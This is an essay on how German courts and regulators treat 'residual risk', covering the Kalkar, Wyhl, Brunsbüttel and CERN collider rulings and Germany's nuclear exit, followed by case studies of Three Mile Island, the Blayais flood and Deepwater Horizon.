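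Marburger's test also leaves uncertainty, because "sufficiently improbable" and "out of proportion" need a value judgement as much as "practically excluded" does. But it makes the trade-off visible. The authority has to say what a safety measure would cost and what it would gain, and both figures can be challenged. An authority that only has to declare an accident practically excluded may never disclose that it took cost into account.

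Neither side deals with accidents that nobody has studied. The court called the uncertainties beyond the threshold "inescapable", which fairly describes what remains after experts have examined a hazard as well as they can, but not a hazard they could have examined at modest cost and did not. The duty to consider all defensible knowledge helps only if somebody has already produced that knowledge, so much depends on how seriously the state takes its duty to look for dangers early.

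### Finished but never fuelled

The ruling let construction continue, but the political argument went on. Four months later, on 14 December 1978, the Kalkar reactor came up for debate in the German parliament, where the judges had said the question belonged. The agenda of the Deutscher Bundestag's *125. Sitzung* (1978) lists an opposition motion on the SNR-300 and a motion by the governing Social Democrats and Free Democrats on a commission of inquiry. Licensing problems and financing had already decisively influenced the project, according to *On the History of the Fast Breeder Project*, a report from the Karlsruhe research centre where the work had begun.

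The Constitutional Court never ruled on whether a core disruptive accident was practically excluded at Kalkar. It had examined only the statute, and the first permit was limited to the site and the outline of the design. The state's licensing ministries, which granted permits in stages, and any administrative court that reviewed their decisions still had to judge whether the accident was excluded.

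The builders finished the plant in 1985. By then the Social Democrats, who governed North Rhine-Westphalia, had turned against nuclear power, and the operator could not obtain an operating licence, so it never loaded the fuel. *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, Willy Marth's 1992 history, attributes the end of the project in March 1991 to politics. The English edition, *The SNR 300 Fast Breeder in the Ups and Downs of its History* (Marth, 1994), counts 34 years of work, from 1957 to 1991. Marth worked on fast reactors at Karlsruhe, so this is an insider's account. The European Nuclear Society, which also speaks for the nuclear field, gives political reasons why the reactor never entered service.

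## Later German rulings: terrorist attack, the CERN collider and the nuclear exit

After 1978, German authorities and courts had to decide whether particular disasters, from earthquakes and burst pressure vessels to hijacked airliners and man-made black holes, were practically excluded. The wording of the Kalkar test barely changed, but courts came to expect authorities to investigate more. In 2011 parliament decided that the country should stop accepting the residual risk of nuclear power, though it let the last reactors run for eleven more years.

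### Mülheim-Kärlich and Wyhl

In December 1979 the Constitutional Court's other panel, the First Senate, confirmed the Kalkar standard and applied it to an ordinary light-water reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich, near Koblenz. The judges rejected a neighbour's complaint, but added that the rules for licensing procedures also serve the duty to protect, so an authority that ignores those rules can violate a neighbour's basic rights.

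Nine years later, on 9 September 1988, the Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest court for disputes between citizens and authorities, annulled the plant's first partial permit. The operator shut the reactor down after only 13 months of power operation. According to *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany* (Winter, 2013), courts annulled several of the plant's permits because of procedural mistakes and disregard of earthquake risks.

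Winter, who has acted as counsel in nuclear cases, calls this a Pyrrhic victory. The plant had already been built, and RWE, the company behind it, sought damages from the state of Rhineland-Palatinate. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Die Dreizehnte Novelle des Atomgesetzes ist im Wesentlichen mit dem Grundgesetz vereinbar* (2016), the later ruling on the nuclear exit, describes the settlement. RWE dropped its lawsuit and its licence application, and in return it could generate 107.25 terawatt-hours in other reactors, about ten years' output of one large plant. People near the original plant no longer faced the earthquake risk, but those near the other reactors had to live with the risk from them for longer.

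At Wyhl, on the Upper Rhine, protesters occupied the building site of a planned reactor for nine months in 1975, and opponents went to court. The administrative court in Freiburg demanded a concrete mantle around the pressure vessel in case it burst. By convention, engineers usually leave this accident out of the design basis and rely on the quality of the steel and on inspections, because emergency cooling cannot keep water in a vessel that has split open. Two higher courts overruled Freiburg for exaggerating the safety requirements. The second was the Federal Administrative Court, on 19 December 1985.

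That judgment nevertheless defined precaution broadly. An authority must consider possible harm even when there is only a suspicion of danger, because science can neither confirm nor rule out the causal link. It must take account of theoretical considerations and calculations as well as engineering experience. The judges also declined to interpret the Atomic Energy Act using the police-law concept of danger. Breuer's upper border, between danger and precaution, therefore lost much of its importance in nuclear licensing, and the lower border, between precaution and residual risk, mattered more.

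The same judgment limited what the courts may do about that lower border. Judges can check whether an authority has investigated thoroughly and made sufficiently cautious assumptions, but they may not replace its assessment of the risk with their own. German lawyers call this the *Funktionsvorbehalt*, the executive's prerogative. After Wyhl, an authority had to study more kinds of harm, but a neighbour who disagreed with its conclusions was less likely to get a court to overrule them. Protest against the Wyhl plant continued, and its opponents won when the state government refused the further permits it needed.

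### An airliner flown on purpose

Analysts can estimate from flight and crash records how often an aircraft will accidentally hit a given site. According to Winter, parliament required new nuclear plants in 1994 to have armour against plane crashes. Germany's last reactors had started up in 1988 and 1989, so no reactor was built under this rule.

Analysts cannot estimate the frequency of deliberate attacks from crash records, because it depends on what attackers want and are able to do, and attackers can look for the least protected target. Analysts also cannot treat attacks as independent events, since hijackers seized four airliners in one morning on 11 September 2001. If engineers exclude accidental crashes because their probability is below one in a million per year, they therefore cannot use that estimate to decide whether to exclude deliberate crashes.

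SSW's *AKW Brunsbüttel wegen fehlenden Schutzes gegen Terrorattacken stillegen*, a statement by a regional party that wanted the Brunsbüttel reactor on the Elbe closed, reports that the state government of Schleswig-Holstein confirmed the reactor had no protection against terrorist attacks with passenger aircraft, as the head of the federal radiation protection office had said. The government explained that such attacks were "völlig undenkbar" (completely unthinkable) when companies built the state's reactors. The builders had not considered such an attack, let alone calculated that it was improbable, and officials who later knew of the gap still let the plant keep its licence.

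The case concerned the store for spent fuel beside the Brunsbüttel reactor. The radiation protection office licensed it for 40 years in the *Genehmigung zur Aufbewahrung von Kernbrennstoffen im Standort-Zwischenlager in Brunsbüttel* (2003), two years after the September 11 attacks. A neighbour sued, and the higher administrative court in Schleswig rejected his case in January 2007. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2008), the Federal Administrative Court, set that ruling aside on 10 April 2008 and sent the case back. According to the anti-nuclear group .ausgestrahlt's *Mögliche Auswirkungen von unfallbedingten Freisetzungen nach Terrorangriffen auf Zwischenlager*, the court has since required precautions against the deliberate crash of an airliner, so officials could no longer dismiss that scenario as residual risk.

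At the second hearing the Schleswig-Holsteinisches Oberverwaltungsgericht (2013) annulled the licence. The judges thought the office had not sufficiently investigated the crash of an Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft, or an attack with newer armour-piercing weapons. Strahlentelex (2015), a newsletter on radiation, reports that the Federal Administrative Court upheld the annulment in January 2015 because proof of safety was missing. The courts needed to find only that the authority had not shown, with up-to-date assumptions, that the store would withstand an attack, not that it would fail.

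The office can fairly be blamed for leaving out the A380, even though the aircraft first flew in 2005, after the licence was issued. The Federal Administrative Court's ruling on the store at the Unterweser plant, *Atomrechtliche Genehmigung* (2012), requires an authority granting a licence to consider developments that are already foreseeable, provided it has enough data to assess them at least roughly. Airbus had announced the aircraft years earlier, and its approximate weight and fuel load were public.

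Acting on the threat was awkward as well as expensive. The exit law of 2002 allowed operators to store spent fuel at their plants and required shipments to French and British reprocessing plants to end by 2005. If a store then lost its licence, the fuel had few other places to go. The store also needed proof that it could withstand an airliner crash, while the reactor next to it, which officials had described as unprotected, kept its right to operate until parliament ended that right in 2011.

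Later rulings leave much of the decision to officials. VGH München's *Urteil v. 08.04.2024* (2024) concerns a suit to have a fuel-storage licence withdrawn. The issues included deliberate crashes of the A380 and of armed military aircraft (Bayerischer Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2024). The court held that authorities choose which attacks a store must withstand and decide case by case where reducible risk ends and acceptable residual risk begins. If their investigation is up to date, judges may only check that the assessment is not arbitrary. Because authorities keep many details of the assumed attacks secret to prevent attackers from using them, outsiders can rarely tell whether the selection was sensible.

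The Verwaltungsgerichtshof Baden-Württemberg (2024) thought that operators probably do not have to protect a nuclear site against direct attack in an armed conflict between states. They do have to plan for terrorism, even if the terrorists act as part of "hybrid" warfare. A missile can do as much damage as a hijacked airliner, and an army is better able to launch one than terrorists are, but defence against an army is legally the state's task and not that of a fuel store's owner.

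### The CERN order of 2010

Nobody in the Brunsbüttel case doubted that spent fuel is dangerous. The Constitutional Court's next important case on residual risk concerned an alleged danger from the CERN collider, which most experts thought did not exist.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, built the Large Hadron Collider in a ring-shaped tunnel about 27 km long, at a cost of €6.3 billion (Cartlidge, 2010, *Law and the end of the world*). The collider accelerates two beams of protons almost to the speed of light and makes them collide at energies planned to reach 14 tera-electronvolts (TeV). Under one theory of gravity, such collisions might produce microscopic black holes. A German woman living in Zürich feared that one of them would grow and swallow the Earth, possibly within five years. She wanted the German government, as a member of CERN, to press for a limit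 on the energy until experiments had refuted this warning. The limit would have kept the collider at energies that older accelerators had already reached.

Two administrative courts turned her down, and on 18 February 2010 a chamber of the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010) declined to hear her complaint. Such an order carries less weight than a full ruling like Kalkar, but the judges explained their reasoning at length. They did not require her to finish the main proceedings in the lower courts first, because no final judgment could be expected before the collider reached the energy she feared, and if the feared event then happened, she would lose her rights for good.

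The judges began with Kalkar's sliding scale. At its top end, a disaster of "apocalyptic" extent must be practically excluded according to current science and technology. The state has to act if there is a comprehensible way for the disaster to happen that scientists discuss or at least cannot completely exclude. It must then take suitable precautions or, if it takes part in the risky activity, stop doing so. But a merely hypothetical chain of events that raises no reasonable doubt about safety is only residual risk.

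Taken literally, the duty to act could have stopped the collider. Physicists did discuss black holes at CERN, if only to explain why they were harmless. The judges avoided this result by setting conditions that a warning has to meet before the state must respond to it:

- It must give a coherent account of how the harm would come about. A demand that the state refute the warning is not enough.
- It must deal with the counterarguments at an adequate professional level.
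- It may not depend on auxiliary ideas that contradict the established knowledge of the field.
- Its causal story must be open to independent checking, and not invented for the one project it is meant to stop.

The complainant did not meet these conditions. She relied on notions such as an "atto-quasar" and "superfluidity" that, by her own account, nobody had published or worked out even in outline. The judges also refused to relax the conditions, even for a warning that the Earth could be destroyed. A large possible harm obliges the state to act only if somebody has first substantiated the warning. Otherwise anyone could block any experiment by predicting a sufficiently terrible outcome, and officials could not tell relevant warnings from prophecies.

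This is in tension with Wyhl, where the Federal Administrative Court told authorities to consider harm even if science could not confirm or deny the causal link. The Constitutional Court explained the difference by comparing the collider with Kalkar and Mülheim-Kärlich. In both reactor cases everyone agreed that the plant contained deadly radioactivity and disputed only whether engineers could control it, whereas at CERN the existence of the hazard was in dispute. The difference is real, but it makes a hazard hardest to raise in court while experts still disagree about whether it exists, which may also be when stopping is easiest.

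The test also covers only doubts within the scientific premises currently considered established. The chance that these premises are wrong, which Ord and colleagues' formula adds to the calculated figure, therefore counts as residual risk, even when it makes up most of the danger. The judges repeated the phrase "unrefuted possible error" from the Kalkar ruling, but thought the government could still rely on well-tested knowledge because it has nothing more certain to go on.

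### The argument from cosmic rays and dense stars

How strong was CERN's safety argument? Its foundation is that nature has already run the experiment. Cosmic rays, which are mostly fast protons and other atomic nuclei from space, constantly hit the atmosphere. If a proton of energy E strikes a proton at rest, the energy available in the collision is about

√(2 E m c²)

where mc² is the rest energy of a proton, about 0.94 giga-electronvolts (GeV). To match the collider's 14 TeV, or 14,000 GeV, E has to be about 14,000² / (2 × 0.94), which is roughly 10^8 GeV. Cosmic rays with that much energy, and more, have struck the Earth throughout its history without destroying it.

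When a cosmic ray hits the Earth, the particles produced fly on at nearly the speed of light, because only one of the two colliding particles was moving. In the collider two protons meet head-on, so some of the products could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. A fast black hole without electric charge might pass straight through the planet, so the Earth's survival would be little evidence that a slow one that stayed would be harmless. CERN's physicists therefore turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which cosmic rays also strike and which are so dense that they should stop even a fast, neutral black hole. If trapped black holes could destroy these stars quickly, astronomers would not see any as old as the ones they observe.

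The argument is much better than a bare claim that a disaster is improbable, because it doesn't rely on the theory that black holes evaporate, which nobody had confirmed by observation, and it uses observations that astronomers made for other reasons. It still depends on models of how black holes would form and grow, and on estimates of how many cosmic rays reach the stars. In an update of CERN's safety review, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) found no risk from black holes or from other hypothetical objects such as "strangelets", lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets.

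All five physicists who signed that report gave CERN's theory division as their address, though one had a permanent post in Moscow. CERN's *Safety of the LHC* says that independent scientists wrote the earlier review, from 2003, and that a committee of external scientists endorsed the 2008 update. That committee, however, advises CERN's governing council. MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole* (2010) noted that the collider guaranteed jobs and careers for a generation of physicists around the world. A physicist with no CERN contract might therefore still want the machine to run.

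The court's conditions make this problem worse. The judges required arguments at a professional level, which only someone trained in the field can make, and a minority position has to fit the knowledge that the majority accepts. They left it to the government to weigh the opinions, and it may rely on the prevailing view. Germany was also one of the 20 states that supported the laboratory. When the same claim returned to the higher administrative court in Münster, which had referred the Kalkar case, the judges again relied on CERN's reports. Vice's *CERN Is Not Creating World-Destroying Black Holes, Court Rules* quotes them as finding "no evidence to doubt the correctness of these safety reports". A review by people with nothing to gain from the collider was never required.

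The physicists' shared interest did not necessarily bias them enough to matter. A disaster would have harmed them too, and a physicist who found a real flaw in the argument would have become famous. A shared interest is more likely to affect how long people keep looking for a flaw than to make them hide one. For example, the gap in the New York collider's safety argument went unnoticed for years.

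Lawyers disagree about what a judge can do in such a case. Johnson (2009) examines at length how a court might handle a request to stop the collider, and Cartlidge reports an American lawyer's view that courts must step in if necessary. The Constitutional Court saw no standard by which judges could settle a dispute in nuclear physics, which is hard to dispute. But its order also obliges the state to exhaust the available sources of knowledge and, in unexplored territory, to seek the broadest possible basis of information. A court could enforce these duties without ruling on the physics. It could ask whether the government had consulted astrophysicists or risk analysts with no stake in the collider, who chose and paid the reviewers, and whether anybody had been asked to attack the safety argument. In the 1970s the American regulator could call General Electric's failure estimate nonsense because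 the regulator employed its own experts. CERN's member states could have hired some for a tiny fraction of the collider's cost.

### Parliament takes back its acceptance

Citizens who want less risk than the courts require can turn to parliament. In the 1978 Kalkar ruling, the judges treated the decision to use nuclear power as parliament's to make, and parliament changed that decision several times over the following decades.

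In 2000 the government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the power companies on an exit from nuclear power, which became law in 2002. The law gave each reactor an amount of electricity it could still generate, based on a total life of 32 years, rather than a closing date. In late 2010 a government of Christian and Free Democrats extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. After the accident at Fukushima in March 2011, the same government ordered the seven oldest of the country's 17 reactors to stop for three months and kept an eighth, already out of service, from restarting, but none of the eight ever ran again.

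Politicians described the accident as a break with the past. Humanistische Union's *Der Zwang zur Entscheidung* reports that the environment minister, Norbert Röttgen, said something had happened that people had always said could not happen. Winter also points out that the governing parties feared heavy losses in several coming state elections because most of the public opposed nuclear power. They lost Baden-Württemberg on 27 March.

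The government appointed an Ethics Commission on safe energy supply, which reported on 30 May 2011. According to Kersten's *A Farewell to Residual Risk* (2012), the commission thought that Fukushima had changed people's perception of the risks of nuclear power, but not the risks themselves. It gave three reasons for a new assessment. First, the accident had happened in Japan, a technologically advanced country, so Germans could no longer assume that it couldn't happen to them. Second, weeks later nobody could say how the accident would end, how much damage it would do or how large an area it would affect. Third, the events that caused it went beyond what the designers had planned for, which exposed the weakness of technical risk assessments built on wrong assumptions.

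In the same month a second body, the Reactor Safety Commission, reported that German plants showed "a high degree of robustness" against earthquakes, floods, aircraft crashes and other events. Parliament cited the first report to justify leaving nuclear power and the second to justify running nine reactors for up to another decade. It voted 513 to 79 for fixed closing dates, with the last three reactors to shut at the end of 2022 (they ran until April 2023). Kersten, a legal scholar, calls this a "delayed acceleration" and sees a strategic use of experts, but he does not find it contradictory, since a country can judge a risk too high to accept permanently and still accept it while it builds a replacement.

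Several power companies complained to the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht), which ruled on 6 December 2016. The court held that parliament could take Fukushima as a reason to speed up the nuclear exit "even without new findings" of danger, to protect public health and the environment. Parliament could also cancel the extra electricity allowance it had granted in 2010 without compensating the companies, because they had only limited grounds to rely on a law that was a few months old.

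It could be reasonable to reassess the risk without other new findings, because the Fukushima accident was itself a kind of evidence. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 14,000 years. If a major release of radioactivity happened once in a million reactor-years, the informal goal of American regulators around 1970, the expected number in that time would be 0.014, and the chance of two or more would be about one in 10,000. There had been at least two, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. An engineer can object that German plants resemble neither the Soviet reactor nor a Japanese plant on a tsunami coast, and the Reactor Safety Commission's findings support this objection. But the record is evidence against the general claim that experts can identify accidents of that rarity in advance.

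The court's reasoning does not depend on this arithmetic. Kersten had argued in 2012 that the constitution lets parliament re-evaluate known risks in light of experience, as long as its reasons are accurate and rational. The ruling supports his view. Under it, a neighbour can force the state to close a plant only by showing that the required precautions are missing, but parliament can close all of them because it no longer wants to bear a risk that the law had allowed.

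The state does have to compensate companies for some of their losses. The court found the exit law partly unconstitutional because RWE and Vattenfall could not use substantial amounts of the electricity promised to them in 2002 within their own corporate groups. It also objected that the law offered no compensation for investments that companies had made in justified reliance on the 2010 extension. Some of the promised electricity came from the Mülheim-Kärlich settlement, so the failure to examine earthquake risk in the 1970s was still leading to claims four decades later. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion.

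### A risk that nobody can insure

The sociologist Ulrich Beck rejected the idea of residual risk. In *Risk Society* (1986) and later books he argued, in Kersten's summary, that industrial societies rest on an unwritten "risk contract". People may take risks that affect others if they take technical precautions and if compensation or insurance covers the damage that still occurs. A large nuclear accident breaks this contract, because no operator can control the damage and no insurer can cover it. On Beck's view, the law makes this danger sound like a small remainder by calling it "residual".

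The legal scholars Kirchmair and Khan defend residual risk by arguing that a free state cannot owe its citizens zero risk. Kersten explains that the constitutional freedoms of research, profession and property protect many activities that carry some risk, so a state that had to prevent every possible harm would have to forbid much of what its constitution protects. The Constitutional Court similarly held in its CERN order that large experiments in basic research would hardly be possible if the state had to exclude every surprise.

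This answers any demand for zero risk, but Beck's criticism does not depend on that demand. A person can accept that some risk is unavoidable and still ask why a plant's neighbours should bear the damage that exceeds the operator's insurance. German law requires financial cover, and the Brunsbüttel storage licence has a section on it, but Beck is concerned with an accident that costs far more than the cover. A better reply is that citizens accept such risks through parliament, which can also decide to end them, as it did in 2011. That reply works only for people whom parliament represents. Kersten counted 143 nuclear plants across Europe in 2012, and Germany's parliament could close only the German ones.

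## Three Mile Island, the Blayais flood and Deepwater Horizon

The German courts had to judge accidents that had not happened. Once an excluded accident happens, investigators can reconstruct how engineers and officials came to exclude it. American regulators had, by convention, left severe reactor accidents out of licensing before one occurred at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. The operator of the Blayais nuclear plant in France had built its dykes to a calculated flood level, and a storm in 1999 drove water over them. In the Gulf of Mexico, officials exempted a deep-water oil well from detailed review because they thought a very large spill was unlikely. When the well blew out in 2010, nobody had a proven way to stop it.

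### Accidents too improbable to discuss

Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has required American agencies to describe the environmental effects of a major project before they approve it. In December 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission proposed how to do this for reactor accidents, which it sorted into nine classes. Class 1 was trivial, Class 8 contained the design-basis accidents, and Class 9 contained chains of failures more severe than designers had to provide for. Applicants had to evaluate the consequences of classes 2 to 8. The commission conceded that a Class 9 accident could be severe, but considered it so improbable that applicants did not need to discuss it.

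The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Accident Considerations Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1980), the policy statement that ended this practice, lists the criticisms of the proposal. One was that the AEC had offered no analysis to show that Class 9 accidents were improbable enough to ignore. The AEC never made the proposal a final rule, but its staff, and later the NRC's, followed it for more than eight years. Since the AEC's figure of 10^-8 a year was only a judgement, a convention kept these accidents out of the reviews.

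The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) provided a proper calculation in 1975. It traced how equipment failures and human errors could combine, and put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. The study did not use the term "Class 9", but people in the field commonly used that term to mean a core melt. On that reading, the new estimate was 5,000 times the AEC's. The study also found that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks in the design basis and could have the same consequences.

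The NRC began to cite the study in its environmental statements but kept the 1971 conclusion. A review group that the NRC appointed in 1977 could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and believed the study had greatly understated their margins of error.

For a few unusual projects, the NRC's staff did discuss Class 9 accidents. They did so for a fast breeder reactor planned at Clinch River in Tennessee, because engineers had much less experience with breeders than with water-cooled reactors. They also did so for a proposal to build floating nuclear plants, because a melted core could fall into the water and do more harm there, although the staff did not think a core was more likely to melt on a floating plant.

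The courts accepted the exclusion for ordinary plants on land. On 26 December 1978, three months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's approval of a plant in Florida. According to a law reporter's summary, ELR's *Hodder v. NRC* (1978), the judges relied on earlier rulings that the NRC did not have to consider Class 9 accidents because they were too improbable.

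### A stuck valve and a rising gauge

The water in a pressurised water reactor is so hot that it would boil at atmospheric pressure. A tank called the pressuriser, partly filled with steam, keeps the pressure high enough to prevent this. At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's Unit 2. The water around the core heated up and expanded, and a relief valve on the pressuriser opened to let off pressure. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open.

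According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), known as the Kemeny Commission, a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators thought the valve had closed, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. The operators judged how much water the system held by the level in the pressurizer. As the pressure fell, water near the core began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level rose even though the core was losing coolant. The operators had learned not to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The top of the core came out of the water and overheated. If they had left the pumps alone, the core would have survived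 despite the stuck valve.

The metal cladding failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. When engineers opened the reactor years later, they found that about half the core had melted. Hot cladding reacts with steam to make hydrogen. During licensing, the utility and the NRC had agreed that a significant amount of hydrogen would take weeks to collect in the containment after a large pipe break. At Three Mile Island, enough collected within ten hours to burn or explode and raise the containment pressure by 28 pounds per square inch.

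The last barrier, the containment, held at Three Mile Island, even though the NRC's staff had not considered core melts likely enough to discuss in their reviews of ordinary plants. Between 13 and 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while about 7.5 million stayed in the reactor's cooling circuit. One projection put the expected number of extra cancer deaths at 0.7 among some two million people living within 50 miles, which means there was about an even chance of none.

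The focus on large pipe breaks also affected training and equipment. A large break requires action within seconds, so designers automated the response. A small leak develops slowly, so operators have time to help or to make things worse. Because licensing followed the single-failure criterion, operators did not train for two independent failures. The training simulator could not show the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell.

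The NRC's reviewers checked only parts labelled "safety-related". The relief valve did not have this label because the block valve behind it could stop a leak. The block valve did not have it either, because the relief valve was in front of it.

In 1975 the NRC considered requiring more instruments for following an accident. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, objected, partly because the instruments would cover Class 9 accidents, which were beyond the design basis. Its opposition delayed the requirement. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the control room could not display the full range of core temperatures, which added to the confusion.

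NRC inspectors concluded that the operators would have prevented the accident if they had followed the procedures for a loss of coolant. The Kemeny Commission replied that the operators did not know they were losing coolant, and that the procedures were inconsistent and misleading. It thought such an accident had been "eventually inevitable", given the state of training, procedures and control rooms. It also thought a few fairly cheap changes to the control room would have made the accident much easier to manage. It put the cost of the accident at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if Unit 2 could be repaired and more if it could not, and the unit never ran again.

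### Eighteen months of warnings

Almost the same thing had already happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. On 24 September 1977 the plant lost its feedwater, and a relief valve opened and stuck. The pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut back the emergency water. Derivan, the shift supervisor that night, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the two events began almost identically. Davis-Besse was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, so the core was not damaged.

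At Babcock & Wilcox, Bert Dunn managed the group that analysed emergency cooling. In a memo of 9 February 1978, Dunn (1978), in *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, warned that at full power the same mistake would possibly, "perhaps probable", have uncovered the core. He proposed that operators might stop the emergency pumps in only two situations:

- The low-pressure pumps, which deliver more water, had been running steadily for about ten minutes at a higher flow than the high-pressure pumps could supply.
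- The pressure had returned to normal, and the water leaving the reactor was no hotter than usual.

Neither condition held at Three Mile Island when the operators cut the flow, so under Dunn's rule they would have had to leave the pumps running. Acting on the memo would have required little more than writing and teaching a new instruction. The accident happened thirteen months after the memo, and the operators had still not received such an instruction.

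Other people also saw the problem. In January 1978 an NRC official warned that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large power company, analysed the problem in a report, and Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply. An NRC inspector tried for five months to get his superiors to act on Davis-Besse, then went directly to two of the agency's commissioners a week before the accident. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and the company had not told its customers. An NRC publication listed the Davis-Besse incident under "valve malfunction" and did not mention that the operators had cut the emergency water.

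A rule had excluded this general type of accident from licensing reviews, but several people knew how this one would happen because they had seen the same sequence begin before. Neither the supplier nor the regulator made anyone responsible for passing that knowledge on to the control room operators.

### The NRC withdraws Class 9

In June 1980 the NRC withdrew the 1971 text. The first reason it gave was that the accidents the text left out made up most of the risk, according to the Reactor Safety Study. From then on, environmental statements had to cover core melts, give about equal attention to the probability of a release and to its consequences, and identify the major uncertainties in the estimates.

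In the same document, the NRC said that the change was no reason to reopen earlier decisions and that it expected the new reviews to reach conclusions similar to the old ones, although nobody had done the new analyses yet. Two of its commissioners, Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford, disagreed. They called this "absolutely inconsistent with an even-handed reappraisal" of a position that had been wrong.

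Describing a severe accident also does not oblige anyone to make it less harmful. In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, a later case reported by ELR, a federal court held that the NRC had not adequately considered design changes that might make such accidents less severe. The NRC's licensing board had refused to consider them because the agency had already declared existing designs safe enough in a policy statement.

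### The missing waves at Blayais

The four reactors at Blayais stand beside the Gironde estuary in south-western France. Engineers calculated how high the water could get and built dykes to match, 5.2 metres above the national reference level facing the estuary and 4.75 metres along the sides. France's Basic Safety Rule I.2.e set out how to calculate the design flood, roughly by combining a very high tide with a rare storm surge. The calculation did not include the waves that a strong wind can raise on the estuary.

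On the evening of 27 December 1999, wind from a severe storm pushed the water up to between 5.0 and 5.3 metres and drove waves over the dykes. According to EPTA's *Monitoring safety and security in nuclear installations*, the water flooded the basements of two fuel buildings at the Blayais plant. The storm also cut grid power to two reactors, which shut down automatically and ran their cooling on diesel generators for about three hours.

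In Unit 1, the flood disabled one of the two pairs of pumps that carry heat away from essential equipment. If it had reached the other pair, the unit would have lost its normal means of removing decay heat. In Units 1 and 2, the flood also disabled pumps that inject water into the core and spray water into the containment after a pipe breaks. No pipe broke that night, so these pumps weren't needed, but the designers meant them to work in any accident. The flood disabled several sets of pumps at once, a common-cause failure like the later one at Fukushima.

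France rated the event at level 2 on the seven-level international scale. Vial, Rebour and colleagues (2002) judge in *Generic results and conclusions of re-evaluating the flooding protection* that the event never endangered the population or the environment. Their judgement is fair, because one pair of cooling pumps and the diesel generators kept working, but the plant had far less protection left than its designers had intended.

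The operator, Électricité de France, had already concluded in a 1998 safety review that it should raise the dykes to 5.7 metres. It planned to do so in 2000, then postponed the work to 2002. On 29 November 1999, four weeks before the storm, the regional authority wrote to ask why. To reach 5.7 metres before the storm, the operator would have had to add half a metre to the front dyke and about a metre to the sides.

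Vial and Rebour (2007) explain in *Results of the Reassessment of the Protection of French Nuclear Power Plants* that the flood called the design basis of the national rule into question, so one local error led to checks at every French plant. *Complementary safety assessments*, a report by the French regulator ASN, describes a revised flood level that accounts for more causes of flooding, including intense rain. Operators sealed gaps between buildings, installed barriers and raised embankments. A later guide sets out a series of reference floods, each of which should have at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded in a year, with an allowance for uncertainty.

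That target applies to each type of flood. With ten types, the chance that at least one exceeds its design level could be close to 1 in 1,000 a year if they are independent. The list also helps only with the causes on it. Before 1999, a more exact estimate of the tide and surge would not have shown that waves had been left out. World Nuclear News' *French nuclear plant weathers storm* (2010) reported that the reactors ran normally through another severe storm, Xynthia, that year. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the new defences work, since they are tested only when the water rises above the old ones.

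### A spill plan with no way to stop the well

On 20 April 2010 gas and oil from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed eleven workers. The rig sank two days later, and oil poured from the broken pipe that had connected it to the sea floor, about 1,500 metres down. A blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves on top of the well, should have stopped the flow, but crews could not activate it.

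The regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), had studied the environmental risks three times. Legal Planet's *Heads in sand, oil in water* (2010), a post on a law blog, lists an impact statement for the national five-year leasing programme, another for a group of lease sales, and a shorter assessment for the sale that included this site, and argues that none of them seriously addressed a large spill from the well. On 6 April 2009 the MMS gave BP's operation a "categorical exclusion", an exemption from detailed review for activities that an agency expects to do little harm. According to SEJ's *US Exempted BP's Gulf Drilling From Environmental Impact Study*, a summary of a press report, the earlier reviews had concluded that a massive spill was unlikely.

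Officials could have denied the exemption under their own rules. emptywheel's *Sheldon Whitehouse Lists the NEPA Exclusions* (2010) quotes the exceptions to it, which included "relatively untested deep water" and new or unusual technology. Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, told the senator who raised these exceptions that his department already knew a lot about the Gulf. He also said Congress gave the MMS only 30 days to approve or reject an exploration plan. No agency can write a full impact statement in 30 days, so the deadline pushed officials towards the exemption. To act on the danger, they would have needed Congress to allow more time, and drilling would have been delayed.

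BP's exploration plan included a worst case. The company told the MMS that it could handle a leak of 162,000 barrels a day from an uncontrolled blowout, as Soraghan (2010) reported for the news service Greenwire. Early official estimates of the actual leak were 5,000 barrels a day, then 12,000 to 25,000. The true rate was higher. *Throwing Precaution to the Wind*, by Zellmer, Mintz and Glicksman, gives a total of nearly 5 million barrels over 86 days, or roughly 57,000 a day.

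BP's planned worst case, 162,000 barrels a day, was therefore almost three times the average daily flow. At that rate, the whole spill would have taken about a month. Planning for a higher flow did not help because BP had no proven way to close a well at that depth once the blowout preventer had failed. It tried several methods before one worked on 15 July. When senators asked about the plan's claim of "proven equipment", BP's top American executive, Lamar McKay, said "we weren't expecting this".

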